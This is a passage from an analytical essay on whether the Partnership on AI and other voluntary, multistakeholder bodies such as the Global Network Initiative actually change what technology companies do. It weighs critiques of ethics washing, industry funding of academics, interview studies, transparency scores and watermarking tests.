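Academic work soon cited Access Now's letter as evidence. In a footnote in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) wrote that PAI's civil society partners "do not appear to have significant influence", and supported this with two quotations from the letter. The inference may be correct, but the footnote adds no independent evidence, so Green and Access Now amount to one source on this point.

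According to Green, some readers thought Ochigame's article had oversimplified by overlooking the many people in technology ethics who exposed and resisted harm, while the scholar Safiya Noble called it "All the way correct". Green thought the two sides were partly using "tech ethics" to mean different things, either a broad public debate or a narrower effort led by industry. Someone could accept Ochigame's account of PAI without accepting that companies had captured the whole field.

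Green also cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, as did Access Now's Fanny Hidvegi. Only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. Metzinger was assigned to draft red lines, and by his account industry representatives had them removed. His account is more direct than the emails about PAI, which do not show who removed what.

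But the European Commission, not industry, had set up the expert group. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that civil society and academics still have little meaningful part in the international AI summits, which governments host. Industry funding therefore cannot fully explain civil society's weakness. Companies may be able to dilute demands wherever they take part and the organisers want their agreement.

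### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer spread, tobacco companies advertised in more than 400 newspapers that they would cooperate with public health experts, and they set up a committee to fund research. The people in charge of its grants, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The companies cited the funding in court as proof of their social responsibility.

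Abdalla and Abdalla presented PAI as one of the technology industry's counterparts to that committee. Their evidence about PAI came from Access Now's letter and The Intercept's article. They wrote that PAI's members outside the large companies had "realized" that no nonprofit had any power, but they were quoting an email from one researcher at one member organisation. Litigation eventually exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable documents from technology companies and said they could not prove an intention to influence academia.

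For "The Grey Hoodie Project", Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked up every tenure-track research professor of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and used published information to check for ties to 14 technology companies. "Direct funding" means a grant or award. "Any tie" also includes funding as a graduate student or postdoc, and past employment, including internships. Professors counted as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

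| Group | Professors | Direct funding, where known | Any tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure excludes 16 ethics researchers for whom there was too little information. Of all 49, 65% had a known tie and 39% had known direct funding. Professors who worked on ethics had received direct funding at the same rate as AI professors in general, which suggests companies were paying for AI research broadly rather than singling out their potential critics.

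Abdalla and Abdalla also reviewed 17 commentaries on AI's social impact in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that ten had at least one author with a financial tie. They acknowledged that four elite universities could not represent all of academia. A bigger limitation is that they counted relationships without comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, so their evidence shows many opportunities for influence but not how often companies changed the research.

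Others have since repeated these figures with fewer qualifications. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which accuses some advocates of "evidence-based" policy of not disclosing industry ties, cites the figures as evidence that the large majority of academic computer scientists have had money or jobs from big technology companies. In the original sample, that was true of 84% of the professors for whom information was available, but only 47% of all the professors.

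*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers. The share of papers at leading AI conferences funded by large technology companies has been falling, while the influence of those papers on citations has grown. However, citations measure attention, and widely cited work can be honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that companies also have power because they control much of the data that researchers need to study their products. A university that refused every corporate grant could still depend on companies for that data.

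### Replies to the ethics-washing charge

PAI's Terah Lyons had answered the charge in a 2019 interview with VentureBeat, more than a year before Access Now left. She accepted that people could see PAI as "a fig leaf for industry", but thought its work showed otherwise. She said the companies' AI researchers, rather than their communications departments, had created PAI.

Lyons also said that companies could not veto work on the grounds that it might make them look bad. The April 2019 report is consistent with this, although it did not criticise any member's product. A company can still affect the result without a veto if staff are looking for wording that everyone can accept.

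Her main argument was that large-scale change requires the most powerful institutions to talk with the least powerful. This is a serious point, because a forum without Google or Microsoft could agree on excellent rules that neither would follow. PAI's approach also relied on company engineers and researchers having enough authority to act on what they learned. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) describes how people with ethical concerns can lose that authority when companies race to release products. Green's example is Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models.

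Lyons expected companies to feel compelled to follow standards they had helped set. People often feel more committed to rules they have helped write. But companies that expect to follow a standard also have a reason to make it easy to meet. PAI wrote in its 2019 report that many members feared this would happen with standards for risk assessment tools.

Elettra Bietti argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), and in a later version in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), that critics were wrong to dismiss ethics as a whole because companies misused the word. Bietti called this dismissal "ethics bashing". Someone who says that lawmakers should ban a technology, or that a company's ethics board is a sham, is already making a moral judgement. Lawmakers also need moral reasoning to decide what to prohibit and why. In Bietti's view, ethics and binding law are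 not alternatives, and a serious commitment to ethics will often lead to a demand for law.

Bietti defended moral philosophy much more than she defended companies. She concluded that corporate ethics efforts were largely a façade because they bring society little benefit while the company controls what happens. The people doing the work cannot follow an argument to a conclusion their employer rejects, and their work can persuade the public that a disputed practice has become acceptable. She noted that IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of outside political pressure, rather than its internal ethics process.

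Bietti also described PAI as "entirely funded by industry stakeholders". This overlooked its philanthropic funders, although PAI says that multi-year grants from its founding companies supported it at first. Bietti recommended more broadly that bodies working on ethical AI should not get all or most of their money from technology companies. PAI would probably still fall just short of that standard.

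Edward Harcourt, a philosopher at Oxford, likewise accepts in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) that ethics washing happens, but he warns against a simple story of bad AI and good people. He argues that people can criticise AI to avoid responsibility for habits and values that the technology reflects. This is a fair warning about self-righteousness, but it has less force against Access Now, whose complaint concerned particular companies and what they would agree to.

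*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) defends companies more directly. It counts at least 24 major AI companies that have pledged to follow ethical principles, in public statements or by joining bodies such as PAI. It also cites employee training, guidebooks and free software for checking fairness as signs that the most committed companies have gone beyond ethics washing. These efforts cost money and may help engineers notice problems, but a company can do all of them and still sell facial recognition to the police.

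## Studies of whether voluntary guidance changes what companies do

Voluntary guidance constrains a company if it leads the company to make a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made, such as losing a sale, delaying a release or publishing embarrassing data. A company can attend meetings, endorse a framework or report on its existing practices without giving anything up, though any of these can lead to a real change later.

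It is hard to know what a company would have done without the guidance. If a company endorses guidance that recommends labelling AI-generated images and then starts labelling them, the guidance may have persuaded it. But the company may also have expected a law, copied a competitor or found labels useful for its own business. To separate these causes, researchers would need internal documents or a comparison with similar companies that had nothing to do with the guidance, but they have mostly had interviews and public statements.

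### Interviews with people who worked with PAI

For *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) interviewed 23 people about synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio that AI has generated or significantly altered. Thirteen came from organisations that had taken part in at least one of two PAI projects: seven from companies, three from civil society and three from the media. The other ten were policymakers who had not taken part, six from North America and four from Europe. Leibowicz included them partly because they might be more critical of PAI.

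One project was the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the Facebook contest that Lyons had cited as an example of incremental change. The other was the Synthetic Media Framework, voluntary guidance that PAI published in 2023 for organisations that create or distribute synthetic media or build tools for it. It covers consent, transparency, and which uses are responsible or harmful. Leibowicz lists ten companies among the participants in the two projects, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

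One civil society interviewee said PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but that there was "just enough distance" between the two. The interviewee thought PAI understood that it would have no place if it did too much for industry. This is plausible, since PAI needs rights groups to be a multistakeholder body. But the threat of losing them is weak if they leave one at a time and PAI can recruit others.

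Interviewees also valued the trust built over years of meetings. A media executive said that with enough trust, people could solve problems instead of taking corporate positions. A civil society advocate described early and continuing conversations in which people felt able to "stretch their institutional perspective". This supports Lyons's call for patience, although an employee who becomes more flexible in a meeting still has to persuade the company.

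People from every sector told Leibowicz that corporate incentives affected whether anyone acted on guidance. One policymaker said companies had two motivations, making money and not breaking the law. An industry interviewee who had worked on voluntary commitments called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind" and said that "without any teeth, it's very difficult". This complaint is more persuasive from someone in the industry who had taken part in PAI's work than it would be from a campaigner. Another industry interviewee was more positive, calling voluntary guidelines "an important first step" towards agreement and saying that legislation should draw on what they reveal. Many interviewees thought guidance could inform regulation but not replace it.

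Participants clearly learned things. One person from the media came away from the Deepfake Detection Challenge believing that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors", because people can find ways to evade them. Leibowicz does not report that any news organisation dropped plans for a detector on this advice, which would have been a change in behaviour. None of the ten prepared questions for PAI's participants was about what their organisations had changed.

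Leibowicz works full time at PAI and led both projects. The paper discloses this, and says that PAI had no editorial control and that the research took place in Leibowicz's own time. Interviewees may have spoken more openly to a colleague, or been less blunt with someone they expected to work with again. Several people declined to take part because of employer constraints. Only three interviewees came from civil society, too few to show much about whether that group's role was shrinking. Leibowicz also recruited from organisations that had joined the projects and did not seek out groups that had left PAI. Access Now is not listed as a participant and appears only in a citation for the remark that some people were frustrated with PAI's closeness to industry.

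### PAI's own progress reports

PAI has published case studies of how organisations applied the Synthetic Media Framework. The BBC wrote one about swapping faces to keep interviewees anonymous, and another describes Adobe's approach to synthetic media. By 2024, Leibowicz and a colleague had drawn lessons from 11 uses of the framework. These case studies are weak evidence that the framework changed what companies do, though they can help other organisations apply it. A broadcaster already has good reasons to protect the people it interviews. Adobe attaches signed data to images so that people can check their origin, but according to Leibowicz, Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times led the initiative behind this method in 2020, three years before PAI published the framework. The framework therefore did not give Adobe the idea, although PAI had worked on synthetic media since 2018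 and could have influenced the companies earlier.

The Partnership on AI's work on foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses, comes closer to measuring change. Its *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, 2025) recommended four ways for developers to share information about what happens after they release a model. It drew on more than 30 stakeholders from academia, civil society and industry, and collected over 70 examples of organisations documenting the effects of their models.

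A year later, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) rated the progress of 13 developers, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports:

| Practice | Progress by leading developers | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about how people use the models | Significant | Limited or moderate (PAI gives both) |
| Support and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
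| Report incidents and violations of usage policies | Moderate | Limited |
| Share feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

The leading developers made the most progress on usage information, which can also serve as advertising, and less on reporting incidents, which can embarrass them. PAI found that developers report child sexual abuse material, but that nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. Developers had also warned of risks to entry-level workers, but had not published research on the abuse of workers or on where their own labour comes from.

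The 13 developers include Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). So PAI was willing to publish unwelcome findings about a group that included its founding companies, even though about half of its revenue comes from corporations. But it summarised the results by comparing leaders with everyone else, which puts little pressure on any one company.

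PAI measured changes but not their causes, and it did not compare developers that had used its guidance with similar ones that had not. It observed that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly led companies to share information privately, so regulation may even have discouraged public disclosure.

Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) mentions that a report from NIST, the US standards agency, cited PAI's 2025 work. The citation may help spread PAI's ideas, but much of NIST's guidance on AI is also voluntary. A policymaker whom Leibowicz interviewed joked that companies send NIST Valentine's Day cards because "there's no enforcement".

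*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an outside measurement, was less encouraging. It gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Developers were especially secretive about how people use their main models and with what effects, which PAI had asked them to document. The drop exaggerates any change in behaviour, because the 2025 index added new questions and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

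### Scores for other voluntary commitments

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. PAI did not run this scheme, so its results are some evidence about voluntary commitments in general rather than about PAI.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did much better on some indicators than on others:

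| Action | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Test models for all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information about risks with government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams enough resources or authority | 2 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

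Every company described what its models could do, and Wang and colleagues point out that the market already rewards this. Very few showed that they had given a safety team real authority, a step that might delay a product. This is roughly what one would expect if companies mainly kept the promises that suited them. However, a low score means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have legitimate reasons to keep some security measures secret.

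The scores may also be too generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The commitments' vague wording made them difficult to judge, and the two people who scored each case initially agreed 76% of the time.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes advice on meeting such commitments. But all six were also among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, in July 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better.

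The White House created no system for monitoring the companies. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can therefore create an illusion of action, much as critics say PAI membership does. They acknowledge that the public record does not show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

#### Marking AI-generated images

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators for visible labels and for hidden marks that software can read. They made at least two pictures with each generator, one of a PhD student and one an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's.

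OpenAI's ChatGPT, Adobe's Firefly and Google's Gemini came from companies in PAI's synthetic media projects. The table separates these three from the other seven systems whose makers had built their own models.

| Systems | Number | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems tested | 50 | 19 | 9 |
| Own model, company in PAI's projects | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Own model, other companies | 7 | 5 | 1 |

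The companies that worked with PAI did slightly better, but three systems are far too few to show that PAI made a difference. Most of their competitors used hidden marks too.

Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies use hidden marks partly for their own benefit. The marks help them keep AI-generated images off their platforms and out of their training data, where such images can degrade new models. Visible labels can put customers off, and few companies use them. Five of the nine systems with visible labels let users remove them, sometimes for a fee.

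Even the hidden marks are not clear evidence that companies acted voluntarily. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, included marking requirements and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Those requirements did not yet apply when the researchers ran their tests, but companies could have been preparing for them. The researchers may also have missed marks that companies had not disclosed.

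### Multistakeholder bodies in other industries

Other industries have much longer experience with multistakeholder bodies. In July 2020, three months before Access Now resigned, the research group MSI Integrity published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a review of 40 such bodies that set international standards on subjects from palm oil to private security. The review drew on a decade of research, including hundreds of interviews, and concluded that "this grand experiment has failed" to protect human rights.

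MSI Integrity's explanation partly resembles Access Now's complaint. Civil society groups usually need companies' support to pass major reforms, and they have less money and time for long procedures. Opponents of a reform can simply delay it. MSI Integrity found that multi-stakeholder initiatives could achieve good results while companies wanted to change, but could do little once that goodwill ran out.

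Many of the bodies also had trouble showing what they had achieved. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect. Eleven of the 18 that could discipline members published the names of those they had suspended or expelled.

A lack of evidence of benefits does not prove there were none, and most of the outside research concerned farming and forestry. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's commentary *Rethinking MSIs* defended four of the bodies. It conceded that all four had "fallen well short of perfect consistency", but argued that they had well-developed ways of holding companies to account and filled gaps governments had left.

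PAI was not among the 40 multistakeholder bodies that MSI Integrity studied. All 40 had some way to assure outsiders that members followed their standards, such as monitoring, reporting or a complaints procedure. MSI Integrity judged these tools too weak, and PAI lacks even these, since it does not audit its Partners against its guidance. MSI Integrity did think multistakeholder bodies were well suited to learning, experimentation and building trust, which are closer to what PAI set out to do.

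### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) was the only technology body in the review. It deals with government demands that threaten privacy or free expression. Companies, civil society groups, academics and investors founded it in 2008. By then, Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data about the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine.

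Unlike PAI, GNI has outsiders assess its member companies every two or three years. According to Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*, the process works like this:

1. An assessor whom GNI has accredited examines the company's policies and a set of real cases, such as a government's request for data.
2. The company corrects factual errors and may suggest revisions and redactions.
3. A committee of GNI members makes an initial decision.
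4. GNI's board decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to follow GNI's principles, "with improvement over time".
5. If not, the board can demand corrections, put the company under special review or end its membership.

This lets civil society representatives on the board see confidential evidence about what a company did in particular cases and vote on whether its conduct was good enough, which they cannot do at PAI. A company also has a reason to keep records and explain its decisions, because somebody will ask about them.

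But the board judges effort rather than results, and companies have tended to pass so far. It found all five companies compliant in 2015/16, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*. In the 2021/22 round, assessors conducted 114 interviews and examined 88 cases, and all 11 companies passed, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies deserved to pass or the standard is lenient, because much of the evidence is confidential and GNI anonymises most of the cases it publishes. GNI also accepts that it cannot check how a company handles each of the thousands of requests it receives a year.

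EFF, a founding member of GNI, resigned on 10 October 2013, after leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Companies could not legally tell GNI about secret orders from the US government. In its letter, EFF (2013) wrote that it no longer believed audits could uncover the resulting weaknesses, "no matter how independent" they were. It also did not want to sign joint statements based on information that companies might be unable to give honestly.

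EFF's reason for leaving was different from Access Now's. It blamed government secrecy more than the companies, and credited GNI with helping to change the companies. It wrote that many large companies now published transparency reports, that GNI's members dealt faster with human rights cases, and that they had made "great strides" without regulation. This is unusually good evidence in favor of a voluntary body because it comes from a critic that was leaving. However, EFF did not separate GNI's influence from that of bad publicity, and the scandals over Yahoo and Google had given companies their own reasons to improve.

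A later resignation, from GNI, more closely resembled Access Now's. Labowitz and Posner (2016), in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, wrote that GNI needed a "credible and transparent system" for evaluating companies, and that its board and members had too little interest in tackling this and other basic problems. GNI had already completed one round of assessments by then, but this did not satisfy members who doubted the rigour of the process.

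*Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025) explains that GNI has since opened the reviews to more of its members. Six companies completed assessments in 2025, including Google, Meta and Zoom. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) lists a dedicated human rights function at Zoom, under senior direction, among the recommendations. A company that follows such a recommendation has at least spent money on something specific, and the next assessor can check whether the company followed it.

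Anjum also reports that Google built its compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, into risk assessments that GNI's principles had influenced. GNI takes this as a sign that voluntary work can prepare companies for regulation. But Google now has a legal duty to assess some of the same risks, which makes GNI's effect harder to measure.
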